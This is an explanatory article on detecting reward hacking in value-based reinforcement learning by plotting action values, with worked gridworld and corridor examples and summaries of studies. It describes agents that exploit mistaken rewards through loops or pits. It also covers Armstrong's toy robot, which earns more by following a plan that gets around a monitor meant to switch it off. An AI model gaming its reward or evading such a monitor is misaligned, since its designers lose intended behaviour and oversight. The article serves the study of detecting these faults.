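# Plotting action values to detect reward exploitation in value-based reinforcement learning

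## Action values, written rewards and reward exploitation

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, its environment returns a number called the reward, and over many attempts the agent shifts towards the actions that bring in more reward. In value-based methods, the agent estimates the reward it can expect from then on for each action in each situation, and it picks the action with the highest estimate. Researchers can print these estimates, called action values, on a map of the task or show them as a heatmap, which lets them inspect the basis of the agent's choices as well as the choices themselves.

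Action values are worth inspecting because people write the reward and can write it wrongly. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face, and collected the reward without stacking anything. In a value-based agent, the action values must encode a preference like this, so a plot of them is an obvious place to look for it.

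### A small navigation task

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process. Sutton and Barto (2018) illustrate it with a five-by-five grid in their textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. The agent's *state* is the cell it stands in, and its *actions* are steps north, south, east or west. A step off the grid leaves the agent where it is and gives a reward of −1. Other steps give a reward of 0, except from two cells in the top row. From A, the second cell, any action gives +10 and moves the agent to the bottom of the same column. From B, the fourth cell, any action gives +5 and moves the agent two rows down. "Markov" means that the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and reward, regardless of the agent's earlier history.

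A *policy* gives, for each state, the probability of choosing each action. The *return* is the sum of the rewards that follow, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. When γ is near 0, the agent's choices depend almost entirely on the next reward, and as γ approaches 1, later rewards count nearly as much. A value below 1 keeps the sum of rewards finite in a task that never ends, such as this one. Sutton and Barto use 0.9.

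The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state s under policy π. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following π from then on. Both depend heavily on the policy. If the agent moves at random, the value of A is 8.8, less than its immediate reward of 10, because the agent lands in the bottom row and tends to bump into the edge. Under the best policy, the value of A is 10/(1 − 0.9⁵), or 24.4, because the agent walks straight back up and collects the 10 again every five steps.

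For the best policy, the action values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation. In words, the value of an action is the reward it brings at once plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the possible outcomes:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \sum_{s',r} p(s',r \mid s,a)\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\,\bigr]$$

Here s′ is the next state, and p is the probability of reaching it with reward r. For a finite process with γ below 1, the equation has exactly one solution. In the cell between A and B, the solution gives 22.0 for west, 18.8 for north, 17.8 for south and 17.5 for east. East has the lowest value although it leads straight to B and its +5. Walking north into the wall is better because the reward is only −1 and the agent stays next to A. The state value is the highest of the four, 22.0, and the *action gap* between the best and second-best actions is 3.2.

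### How an agent learns its values

Solving the equation directly requires full knowledge of the environment and a great deal of computing. Sutton and Barto put backgammon at about 10²⁰ states, enough to occupy the fastest computers of their day for thousands of years. Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates the values from experience instead. The agent starts with a table of arbitrary numbers, often zeros, and after each step it corrects one entry:

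$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\bigr]$$

Q(s,a) is the current estimate of the value of the action just taken, r is the reward received, and s′ is the resulting state. The term with the maximum is the agent's estimate of the best it can do from s′. The target is r plus that discounted maximum, and the square bracket contains the difference between the target and the old estimate. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that difference is added to the old estimate.

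Suppose every entry in the table starts at 0 and α is 0.5. The agent leaves A for the first time and receives 10. The target is 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 10, so the entry for that action moves from 0 to 5. Later the agent steps west from the cell between A and B. It receives nothing, but the target is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the entry for west moves from 0 to 2.25. This second update is called *bootstrapping* because the agent corrects one estimate using another, without waiting for the later rewards. Both entries are still far below their final values of 24.4 and 22.0.

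Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the estimates converge to the optimal action values with probability 1 if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and stores the values discretely, as in a table. To meet the first condition, agents usually take a random action some small fraction of the time. The theorem applies to whatever reward the agent receives, so if that reward contains a mistake, the estimates converge to the values that are optimal for the mistaken reward.

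Tables do not scale to camera images or game screens, so a deep Q-network replaces the table with a neural network that takes in the state and outputs one value per action. In 2015 Google DeepMind reported that such an agent played 49 Atari games at about the level of a professional human tester. The update keeps its form, but it now adjusts weights that all states share, so an update for one state also changes the values of others, and the convergence proof for tables no longer applies. An actor-critic agent uses one network, the critic, to estimate values and a separate one, the actor, to choose actions. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) uses both designs. Its discrete-action agent, a variant of the deep Q-network called DDQN, takes the action with the highest Q. In its continuous-control agent, TD3, the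 actor picks the action, which may not be the one the critic rates highest.

### Reward exploitation

So far there has been one reward function. From here on there are two. The *written reward*, R, is the one the agent trains on. The *intended reward*, R\*, would express what the designers want, and the agent never sees it. Let $J_R(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy π under the written reward, averaged over the states in which the agent may start, and $J_{R^*}(\pi)$ the same under the intended reward. Opryshko and colleagues say that an update from policy π to policy π′ induces reward hacking, or reward exploitation, if

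$$J_R(\pi') > J_R(\pi) \quad\text{but}\quad J_{R^*}(\pi') < J_{R^*}(\pi).$$

For example, in a modified version of the textbook grid, the designers want the agent to visit B, and the +10 at A is an error; the intended reward there is zero. The agent starts in the cell between A and B. With policy π, it steps east to B and then circles between B and its landing cell, which earns 16.6 under either reward. With policy π′, it steps west to A and then circles between A and its landing cell, which earns 22.0 under the written reward and nothing under the intended one. A change from π to π′ therefore meets both conditions.

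An agent whose return falls under both rewards has simply got worse, so it does not meet the definition of exploitation. A mistaken reward also need not lead to exploitation. In Box Moving, a gridworld task from Opryshko and colleagues, the agent is supposed to move a box upwards by stepping on arrows. In one version, a cell at the bottom gives a spurious +5, and the reward-maximising agent keeps returning to it over the down-arrows, pushing the box the wrong way. In another version, the equally spurious +5 is at the top, where collecting it does not interfere with moving the box, so there is no exploitation. A bright patch on a heatmap around an unplanned reward is therefore a reason to look further, but it does not prove exploitation.

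*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a related but different concept, hackability, as a property of a pair of reward functions, relative to an environment and a set of policies. The pair is hackable if the set contains two policies that the reward functions rank in opposite orders. The definition doesn't require any agent to have learned anything. In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the written reward counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms on the written reward (1 to 0) but lower on the true reward (1 to 2). If the written reward counts the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, even though the written reward still omits the kitchen.

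That example allows only deterministic policies. When Skalse and colleagues also allow every policy that chooses randomly among actions, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one of them assigns every policy the same value. Almost any imperfect reward is hackable in this sense, so calling a reward hackable helps little in judging a particular agent, which requires evidence about what the agent has learned.

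### Three sets of values

A reader can take a plot of action values to show any of three things: the *learned values*, which are the agent's current estimates; the *optimal values under the written reward*, which are the exact solution of the Bellman equation for R; or the values under the intended reward. These differ in the altered grid. Suppose that an agent whose table started at zero found B early, explored too little and never stepped onto A, but learned everything else well. The values for the cell between A and B are then as follows.

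| Action | Learned values | Optimal, written reward | Optimal, intended reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| West, to A | 0.0 | 22.0 | 7.9 |
| North, into the wall | 13.9 | 18.8 | 13.9 |
| South | 13.5 | 17.8 | 13.5 |
| East, to B | 16.6 | 17.5 | 16.6 |

The gap between the first two columns is a learning fault. The agent has failed to find the best policy for the reward it was given, and more exploration would close the gap. Estimation error can also cause the opposite learning fault, overestimation, in which learned values exceed anything the agent goes on to collect. The gap between the last two columns is a reward fault, which more learning cannot close because the agent has no access to the last column. Krakovna and colleagues make the same distinction when they attribute specification gaming to a misspecified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm.

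The two faults can mask each other. This agent goes east, as its designers want, only because it has learned badly, and it will turn west if they fix its exploration. Krakovna and colleagues point out more generally that a very good algorithm may find an unintended solution that a poorer one misses, so the poorer one ends up closer to what the designers intended.

The last column assumes the best policy for the intended reward. The agent's *own* policy can also be evaluated under that reward, and its value is zero if the agent circles through A. A difference in level between the second and third columns does not always matter. In a task without an end, adding a constant c to every reward raises every value by c/(1 − γ), which is 10c in this grid, and does not change the agent's choices. Harmful reward faults change the order of the actions, as here, where west ranks first in the second column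 and last in the third.

Any value-based agent provides its learned action values. Researchers can also compute the optimal values under the written reward when the problem is small. They usually can't compute the values under the intended reward, because designers who could write that reward down would normally have trained the agent on it. In test environments, though, researchers often keep an independent measure of the task hidden from the agent. A plot of a trained agent therefore nearly always shows only the learned values, and readers have to infer the other two sets.

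### Why plot the values at all

The case for plotting rests on how directly these numbers drive behaviour. A *greedy policy* takes the action with the highest learned value in each state:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a Q(s,a)$$

State values alone don't show which action is best unless one also knows where each action leads. Action values already include that information, as Sutton and Barto point out, so the action with the largest value in a cell is the one the agent would choose there. One can therefore see, without running the agent, what it would do in states it rarely visits and how far the value of that action exceeds the others. The plot predicts behavior slightly less accurately for an agent that sometimes acts at random, and less accurately still for an actor-critic agent, because it then shows only the critic's estimates.

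An experiment by Opryshko and colleagues is relevant to what such a plot could detect, although it tested a training safeguard, not plots. The safeguard screens each new piece of experience by forecasting, over many updates, how the agent would behave if it learned from it. When they cut the forecast to a single update and compared the policy just before and just after, the safeguard no longer prevented exploitation reliably. Their explanation is that the policy changes only once the critic gives the new behaviour a higher value, and by then the learned reward model already scores it higher too. For a greedy agent, a turn to exploitation therefore has to appear in the action values as one action overtaking another, but the same crossing appears when an agent discovers a legitimate shortcut.

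## How an exploited reward spreads through the action values

A mistaken reward first changes only the action value of the move that earns it. The change then spreads, because every action value includes the discounted value of the next state. After enough updates, the mistaken reward affects action values in distant cells, and the agent may head towards it from the far side of the map.

A corridor of fourteen cells, numbered 0 to 13 from left to right, illustrates the process. At each step, the agent moves left or right. The designers want it to reach cell 13, which earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode. Because of an error in the reward function, each move from cell 1 into cell 0 earns 1, and the agent can leave and re-enter cell 0 any number of times. All other moves earn nothing, and moving left from cell 0 leaves the agent in place. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

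### A single reward, carried backwards

To leave exploration aside, suppose a programmer knows the rules of the corridor and can recalculate the whole table at once. A *full backup* uses the Bellman equation to compute a new value for every action from the previous table. It is called a backup because, as *Finite Markov Decision Processes* explains, these updates transfer value back to a state from the states that follow it.

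If the table starts with zeros, the first backup changes two entries. Stepping right from cell 12 becomes worth 10, and stepping left from cell 1 becomes worth 1. The second backup changes three more. Stepping right from cell 11 becomes worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and stepping left from cell 2 or right from cell 0 becomes worth 0.9. Each later backup carries both rewards one cell further. After n backups, an entry equals the most discounted reward the agent could collect in n moves, starting with that action.

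The size of what arrives depends on the distance. If the agent collects a single reward R on its d-th move, there are d − 1 moves before it, and each of them multiplies the reward by γ once. If every move also costs c, the discounted costs come off the total:

$$Q = \gamma^{d-1}R - c\,(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{d-1}) = \gamma^{d-1}R - c\,\frac{1-\gamma^d}{1-\gamma}$$

The value is therefore highest for the move that collects the reward, and it shrinks with every move the agent must make beforehand. On a heatmap this produces a peak with a slope around it. Without step costs, a reward of 10 gives values of 10, 9, 8.1 and 7.3 at distances of one to four moves when γ is 0.9. The value halves about every 7 moves at this γ and about every 69 at γ = 0.99, so with the higher γ a small map can look almost evenly bright. Step costs make the slope steeper. With a cost of 0.5 per move and γ = 0.9,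 the value ten moves out drops from 3.87 to 0.62. Since d counts moves, a cell just behind a wall from the reward can be much darker than its straight-line distance suggests.

The formula does not account for whether the designers meant to give R, so a mistaken one-time reward makes the same peak as an intended one of the same size.

### A reward the agent can collect repeatedly

The error in the corridor is of a more troublesome kind, because the agent can go back for more. Suppose it collects r on its next move and again every k moves after that. Once it has gone round, it faces exactly the same prospects as before, only k moves later. So its value V satisfies V = r + γᵏV, which gives

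$$V = r + \gamma^k r + \gamma^{2k} r + \dots = \frac{r}{1-\gamma^k}$$

*Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) derives the same expression for the cost of a cycle, but replaces r with the discounted total for one lap, so the formula also covers a loop with several rewards.

In the corridor, r = 1 and k = 2, so the loop is worth 5.26 at γ = 0.9, 10.26 at γ = 0.95 and 50.25 at γ = 0.99. The goal gives a reward of 10 once, so it is worth 10γ^(d−1) from d moves away. At γ = 0.9 this is 5.31 from seven moves away and 4.78 from eight, so an agent in cell 1 would prefer the goal only if it were at most seven moves away. Doing a few laps first would not help, because one lap followed by the goal is worth 1 + 0.81G, where G is the value of leaving now, and this is less than G whenever G exceeds 5.26. At γ = 0.95 the agent never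 prefers the goal, since even a goal one move away is worth only 10. At γ = 0.99 the goal's reward would have to exceed 50.25 for the agent to prefer it, even though the erroneous reward is only 1.

A penalty c on every move lowers the value of the loop by c/(1 − γ). The loop's value stays positive as long as r exceeds the total discounted penalty over one lap, which is 1.9c for a two-move loop at γ = 0.9. The corridor's loop would therefore still have positive value with a penalty of 0.5 per move, but not with 0.6.

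Some rewards are designed to have no such loops. *ViStep-RL* (2026), a training method for agents that carry out long visual tasks, rewards each step according to a progress score between 0 and 1. It calls a reward *loop-neutral* if the rewards sum to zero whenever the score returns to its starting value. It proves that a reward is loop-neutral only if it equals h(new score) − h(old score) for some function h. Using the score itself as the reward at every step is not loop-neutral. An agent that holds its score at 0.8 for 20 steps without finishing receives a total reward of 16, while one that climbs steadily to completion over the same 20 steps receives 10.5.

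The theorem applies to undiscounted sums, but most value-based agents discount future rewards. If the corridor had a penalty of 1 for stepping back out of cell 0, the rewards in a lap would sum to zero, but the penalty would come one move after the reward and so be discounted more. Circling would still be worth 1/(1 + γ), or 0.53 at γ = 0.9, which is low enough that heading for the goal would have a higher value from every cell.

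Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, studied how discounting affects agents trained on human reward. Human trainers tend to praise more than they criticise. In data from two earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers gave more positive than negative reward in total. A task is therefore likely to contain some loop that gives net positive reward, which Knox and Stone call the problem of positive circuits. They fitted reward models to the feedback of 19 trainers on mountain car, a task in which a simulated car must rock back and forth to get up a hill, and trained agents on each model at a range of discount factors. With γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and with γ = 0.99, 18 did. Yet all 19 agents collected more predicted human reward per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. The researchers watched agents trained on five of the models, and each was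 repeating a loop.

This fits the definition of reward exploitation, with a learned model as the written reward. Knox and Stone acknowledge one weakness, which is that the trainers had originally taught an agent that looked only at immediate reward and might have given different feedback to one that looked ahead.

### The visible signs

After enough backups, the values in the corridor converge to those below for γ = 0.9. Cell 13 is omitted because the episode ends there, so its value is zero.

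| Cell | State value | Best move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.74 | right |
| 1 | 5.26 | left |
| 2 | 4.74 | left |
| 3 | 4.26 | left |
| 4 | 4.30 | right |
| 5 | 4.78 | right |
| 6 | 5.31 | right |
| 7 | 5.90 | right |
| 8 | 6.56 | right |
| 9 | 7.29 | right |
| 10 | 8.10 | right |
| 11 | 9.00 | right |
| 12 | 10.00 | right |

The action values peak at cell 1, away from the goal, as well as at cell 12, beside it. The peak at cell 1 is only about half as high, but a greedy agent that starts anywhere in cells 0 to 3 will never finish the task. Someone who looked only for the brightest cell would find cell 12 and miss the problem.

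The arrows in cells 0 and 1 point at each other. An easy check is to follow the arrows from a starting cell. If the task should end but the path returns to where it began, the loop needs an explanation, though the reward may not be at fault. Georgiev and colleagues give an example with six positions in a line, where a move from position x costs x + 1 and the goal is at the far end. The agent can also stay at the start forever, at a cost of 1 per move. At a discount factor of 0.9, staying costs a total of 10 and walking to the goal costs 11.4, so the agent never leaves. At 0.95, staying costs 20 and walking costs 13.1, so the agent walks to the goal. The costs here may be exactly what the designers care about, and the discount factor alone causes the loop. Heavier discounting favors this costly loop, whereas lighter discounting favors the rewarding loop in the corridor.

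The preferred action changes between cells 3 and 4. In cell 3, left is worth 4.26 and right 3.87; in cell 4, left is worth 3.84 and right 4.30. The action gap is smaller in these two cells than anywhere else in the corridor, so small errors in learned values are most likely to change behaviour there. The position of this boundary depends on γ. At 0.95 it lies between cells 6 and 7. At 0.99 there is no boundary, because even an agent next to the goal can get 10 by stepping onto it and 45.0 by turning round and walking to the loop.

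Plotting the state value along a run gives another sign of exploitation. For an agent that starts in cell 4, the value climbs to 10 and drops to zero when the episode ends. For an agent that starts in cell 3, it climbs to 5.26 and then alternates between 5.26 and 4.74 for as long as the run lasts. It shows no overall decline because the expected future reward is the same on every lap. If the episode has a fixed length and the agent's state includes the time, however, the loop's value falls as fewer laps remain.

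All these signs follow from arithmetic, and Knox and Stone's experiment supports them only indirectly, through behaviour and reward totals. They can also appear when the reward is working as intended. In a task meant to go on forever, such as the textbook grid with its repeating +10, the best policy also goes round in a circle, and its values stay high throughout.

### Why the brightest cell may not be the paying one

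In the corridor, the agent collects the mistaken reward on entering cell 0, but the local peak in state value is at cell 1. A state value counts only rewards still to come, so it is highest just before the agent collects the reward. Cell 0 has the same value as cell 2, where no move earns an immediate reward. For the same reason, the goal cell has a value of zero even though it has the largest reward on the map attached to it. In the textbook grid, the peak is at the special cell A because the agent receives the reward of 10 on leaving that cell.

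States near a large reward can also have higher values than a state with a smaller reward. In the textbook grid's optimal values, the cells beside and below A are worth 22.0, although stepping from them onto A earns no immediate reward. B, where every action earns 5 immediately, is worth only 19.4. A reader who took colour to show immediate reward would therefore rank three cells with no reward of their own above B. To find the source of the reward, one can subtract the discounted value of the next state from each action's value. If the values are exact, the difference is the immediate reward. For the step from cell 1 to cell 0, it is 5.26 − 0.9 × 4.74 ≈ 1.

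### When the exploit appears

The table above describes the corridor after the values have settled. Before then, a plot can hide the exploit. From the third backup to the ninth, only the loop's reward has reached cell 3, so left has the higher value. At the tenth backup the goal's reward reaches cell 3, where it is worth 3.87, and right becomes the preferred action. The loop's value keeps growing because every two backups add another lap, and at the twenty-fifth it reaches 3.92 in cell 3 and permanently overtakes the goal's. A plot made after twenty backups would therefore show cell 3 favoring the goal.

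Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, built a toy model in which the same thing happens with a less obvious exploit. *AI Risk Demos*, a web page of such demonstrations, dates the idea to September 2015. A robot on a small grid earns reward for pushing boxes into a hole. The designers want it to push in only one box, and an automatic monitor switches it off once it has. But further boxes also earn reward, and the robot can collect more by following a longer plan that gets around the monitor.

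Armstrong later programmed a simplified version with few enough states that he could compute the whole table of action values by repeated full backups. The number of backups equals the number of moves the robot can look ahead. The robot's greedy behaviour changed with the number of backups as follows.

| Full backups | Result |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | The robot moves at random |
| 3 | It ends its own run quickly, which limits its losses |
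| 6 | It carries out the intended plan and the monitor switches it off |
| 17 | It carries out an unintended plan for the first time |
| 18 | It carries out that plan efficiently |
| 20 | It carries out the most efficient unintended plan |
| 32 | The values for the most efficient plan are correct |
| 45 | The whole table is correct, for every starting position |

From the sixth backup to the sixteenth, the robot did what its designers wanted, although the reward was wrong all along. An exploit that takes many moves cannot affect the choice at the start until backups have carried its payoff back through all of those moves. The payoff reaches nearby states much sooner. A plot that covers unusual states, including ones the robot hasn't yet learned to reach, should therefore show an exploit earlier than a plot of the starting position alone. The table also shows that the order of the actions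 settled before their values did, since the robot chose the most efficient plan twelve backups before the values for that plan were correct.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested this dependence on depth in Camera Dropbox, a gridworld based on Armstrong's. The written reward gives +1 for every box in the hole, while the intended reward gives +1 for the first and −1 for each one after it. Each step subtracts 0.01 and an episode lasts at most 50 steps, so the penalty for the extra steps needed to add a second box is always smaller than the written reward for that box. The researchers ran a chosen number of backups, M, and then let the agent act greedily on the result. With small M and no other guidance, the agent failed at the task, and with larger M it learned to exploit the reward. In a variant where the exploit needed more preparation, M could be larger before exploitation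 began. The MONA method uses this result by keeping M at 1 and adding an overseer's judgement of each action to the reward, so that the agent can do the task without looking far ahead.

An agent that learns from experience, without full backups, must find the exploit by chance often enough for its value to spread back to earlier actions. According to *AI Risk Demos*, a deep Q-network in Armstrong's original grid needed perhaps 100,000 trials to learn the unintended plan. Random moves had to complete the plan before the network could assign value to any of its steps, and each success made the earlier moves only slightly more likely.

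How much an agent explores also determines which parts of the plot are reliable. Georgiev and colleagues ran Q-learning 100 times on each of several mazes and compared the learned value tables with exact ones. In a representative maze, agents that explored on at most half of their moves found the correct value of the starting cell but never got the whole table right. When 90% of moves were exploratory, the whole table was right in every run. A plot can therefore be accurate along the agent's usual route but wrong in a corner of the maze that contains an exploit.

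The delay was visible in the behaviour of Knox and Stone's mountain car agents. With γ = 1, the agents performed well at first, for a length of time that varied between reward models, and then quickly fell to the worst possible score. Anyone who stopped training before the fall would have seen only good performance.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) describes a related case with neural-network policies. In the data that Farquhar and colleagues released, ordinary reinforcement learning ends with exploitation in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with learned ones and trained for between 768 and 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. The best of these runs showed no exploitation but achieved the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes the low figure to under-optimisation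 and concludes that learned overseers can preserve safety but greatly reduce capability. Neither runs this short nor action-value plots made equally early can show whether exploitation would appear with more training.

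## A worked gridworld where two different faults look the same

Stopping a training run too early can hide an exploit. It can also leave an agent with behavior that looks like an exploit but isn't one. In July 2026 the developers of a browser-based tool for teaching Q-learning published an experiment that shows a false exploit and a real one on the same map, with only one number in the reward changed between them.

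### One map, two destinations

The map is a five-by-five grid, and every move has a predictable effect. The goal is eight moves from the start, and entering it gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. Entering either of two pits also ends the episode, and the nearer pit is four moves from the start. Each move that doesn't end the episode gives a reward of −0.1, and γ is 0.95. The developers set the reward for entering a pit to +5 in one version and +20 in the other.

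Working backwards from the end of a route gives the value of each move. The move into the goal is worth 10. The move before it is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.1 = 9.4, and the one before that 0.95 × 9.4 − 0.1 = 8.83. The same calculation for the pits starts from 5 or 20.

| Move along the route | To the goal | To a pit at +5 | To a pit at +20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 6.38 | 4.00 | 16.86 |
| 2nd | 6.82 | 4.32 | 17.86 |
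| 3rd | 7.29 | 4.65 | 18.90 |
| 4th | 7.77 | 5.00 | 20.00 |
| 5th | 8.29 | | |
| 6th | 8.83 | | |
| 7th | 9.40 | | |
| 8th | 10.00 | | |

With the pits at +5, the best policy from the start still goes to the goal, because that is worth 6.38 and going to a pit is worth 4.00. Even an agent right beside a pit should turn down the 5 if it can reach the goal in eleven moves or fewer. With the pits at +20, the best policy from the start goes to a pit instead, and even an agent one move from the goal should turn back for a pit if one is within twelve moves.

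The best destination changes when the pit's reward is somewhere between 5 and 20. The developers located the threshold numerically at 7.774, and the table shows where that number comes from. The agent's first three moves don't affect the comparison, because they give the same rewards and discount what follows by the same amount whichever destination it chooses. On the fourth move, an agent heading for the pit collects the pit's reward, while one heading for the goal still has five moves to make, which are worth 7.774 together. The pit is therefore the better destination when its reward is greater than 7.774.

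### The same behaviour in every run

The developers trained tabular Q-learning agents on each version for 600 episodes, with 30% of moves chosen at random. They repeated the training with ten seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices. The trained agent went to a pit in all ten runs with the pits at +20 and in all ten with the pits at +5.

The +20 agents learned the best policy for the reward they were given, but that reward was wrong. The +5 agents had a reward that favoured the goal, but they didn't learn the best policy for it and collected 4.00 when they could have had 6.38. The developers call the +5 result a failure of exploration and admit that they first mistook it for reward hacking.

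The two faults are easy to confuse on a plot. Once learning settles, the values along the agent's route should match the pit columns of the table, so both heatmaps brighten towards the pit and their arrows lead into it. The values differ by a factor of about four, but this difference is hidden if each plot has its own colour scale. Following the arrows to look for a loop exposed the fault in the corridor, but there is no loop to find here because both routes end in the pit.

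Inferring the agent's aims from its behaviour does not help either. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) uses the term *reward-result gap* for the difference between the reward an agent trains on and the reward its policy suggests it is pursuing. The paper lists insufficient exploration as one cause. A +5 agent seems to be pursuing a reward that ranks pits highest, although its written reward does not.

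Under Opryshko and colleagues' definition, whether the +5 agent counts as exploiting its reward depends on the comparison policy. Switching from walking to the goal to walking into the pit lowers the written return, so it does not qualify. But suppose the agent used to pace back and forth forever, and the designers intended a reward of −10 for entering the pit. Switching to the pit then raises the written return from −2 to 4.00 and lowers the intended return from −2 to −8.86, which meets both of the definition's conditions.

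The developers' test is stricter, since they ask whether the behaviour is optimal under the written reward. It also predicts the effect of more training. With enough exploration, a +5 agent would come to prefer the goal, while a +20 agent would still prefer the pit.

### Why the agents missed the goal

A pit is closer than the goal, so an agent moving at random is likely to fall into one first. It then learns to return there, and each return ends the episode before the agent can get further. In the +5 runs, 100% of training episodes ended in a pit, so the goal's reward had little or no chance to enter the table.

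Random moves do little to correct the habit once it has formed. If 30% of moves are random and there are four actions, the agent takes each action it does not prefer with probability 0.075. Suppose it stands beside the pit, five moves from the goal, and the arrows in every cell along the way point back. It would need five particular random moves in a row, which has a probability of about 2.4 in a million. This is a worst case, because the arrows in rarely visited cells may point anywhere, but it shows why 600 episodes can be far too few.

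Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, analyse this weakness for agents that mostly act greedily and sometimes at random. Such agents gather most of their experience close to the route they already prefer. The paper illustrates the consequences with three versions of a grid in which the best policy is always to walk straight to a distant goal:

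- If only the goal gives a reward, the agent needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with the length of the walk.
- If small rewards mark the way to the goal, the agent learns much faster.
- If the small rewards lead to a different corner, the agent follows them there, gets stuck, and again needs exponentially many episodes to discover the goal.

The third grid has the same fault as the +5 pits. In the unfavourable cases, Dann and colleagues' bound on the number of episodes grows about 13-fold with each extra move, given four actions and 30% random moves.

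The effect also appears in a much larger maze. *The many faces of optimism* (Szita and Lőrincz, 2008) uses a 50-by-50 maze with a reward of 1,000 in the corner opposite the start and 500 in each of the other two corners. An agent that made 20% of its moves at random never found the 1,000 in 20 runs, and one that made 40% at random found it in 4 of 20. The paper's proposed method, which assumes that any untried action leads to a very large reward until experience shows otherwise, found it in all 20.

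That result suggests checking a suspicious agent by retraining it with better exploration. If the suspicious behaviour goes away, poor exploration is the likely cause. On the +20 grid, better exploration would only bring the agent to the pit sooner.

The reward is still partly responsible for the failure in the +5 case. On the original grid, agents with 5%, 30% and 100% random moves all learned the best route within 600 episodes. The edit made the same training fail, although it left the best policy from the start unchanged. A designer might reasonably want to change the reward as well as the exploration, but could not say that the agent had found a better way to score.

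### Comparing the learned values with exact ones

The developers told the two cases apart by *value iteration*, which repeats the full backup described for the corridor until the values stop changing. It computes exact values from the rules of the map, so the result does not depend on which cells an agent has visited. If the exact and learned policies differ, the agent has not finished learning, as on the +5 grid, where the exact values led to the goal and the learned values led to a pit. If the policies agree and the behaviour is still unwanted, the reward is at fault, as on the +20 grid, where both led to a pit.

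This comparison is only useful if the learning program works, so the developers first tested it on the original grid. They trained for 50,000 episodes, again with ten seeds, and made smaller corrections to an entry as the agent tried that action there more often. Several routes across a grid can be equally short, so they counted a cell as correct if the learned best action was any of the optimal ones. On average 98.5% of the cells were correct, and no run had more than one wrong. The largest error in a state value averaged 0.34. As in the mazes of Georgiev and colleagues, the mistakes were in cells the agent rarely visited, which here were the ones far from the start.

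On the +5 grid, by contrast, the mismatch was on the agent's route, where the agent had the most experience. The percentage of matching cells can still be high in this case, because a route to a pit and a route to the goal may share their first three moves and differ only at the fourth. Following both sets of arrows from the start to see where they end is a safer check.

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning to write a reward for a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as much time as possible fed, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The researchers used value iteration to compute an approximately optimal policy for each reward, then checked whether that policy kept the agent fed for as long as the policy for a reward that counts only time spent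 fed.

Fifty-three percent of the rewards failed this test in at least one layout. One participant's reward was wrong in the same way as the +20 pits. It was positive for being hungry but not thirsty, so the best policy under it was to stay at the water and drink indefinitely.

The same experiments contain a counterpart to the +5 pits. A deep Q-learning agent trained with one reward, from a set that had passed the test in the easier layouts, earned a total task score of 232,055 over training. An agent trained with the same reward using A2C, an actor-critic method, scored 107, which Booth and colleagues take as a sign that it never learned the best policy.

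A value iteration result holds only for the layout and discount factor used to compute it. In Booth's study, 25 of the 30 rewards passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. The result for the +5 pits also depends on both settings. If the goal were fifteen moves from the start, the threshold would fall from 7.774 to 4.83. Lowering γ to 0.85 on the original map would reduce it to 4.90. In either case, a pit worth 5 would be the best destination, so the behaviour that counts as failed exploration here would be optimal under the written reward.

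### Where the agent has been

A *visitation map* shows how many times the agent has been in each cell. The teaching tool records individual steps so that students can draw this map and set it beside the value heatmap. For a +5 agent, it would show many visits around the pits and almost none at the goal. The low values near the goal would then be mostly left over from the start of training, which makes them poor evidence of what the goal is worth.

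*Q-Measure-Learning for Continuous State RL* (2026) makes this comparison on a stock-keeping problem, using exact values as a benchmark. When the agent's random choices covered every stock level, the learned values had the right shape but were uniformly too high by about 0.1. In a second run, the agent reached only one corner of the state space, and its values were accurate there but unreliable elsewhere.

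The map alone can't identify the fault. A +20 agent also has good reason to go to the pits and avoid the goal, so its map may look much the same. The map does show which learned values rest on experience, and therefore whether the agent had enough experience of both the pit and the goal to compare them.

Unvisited cells can also be bright, because their colour depends on the values in the table when training began. Some agents start with very high values everywhere, which encourages them to explore, so the brightest areas on their heatmaps may be the ones they have visited least. Szita and Lőrincz store the value of expected reward separately from the value of exploring, so a plot of the reward part alone leaves out this artificial brightness.

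### Without exact values

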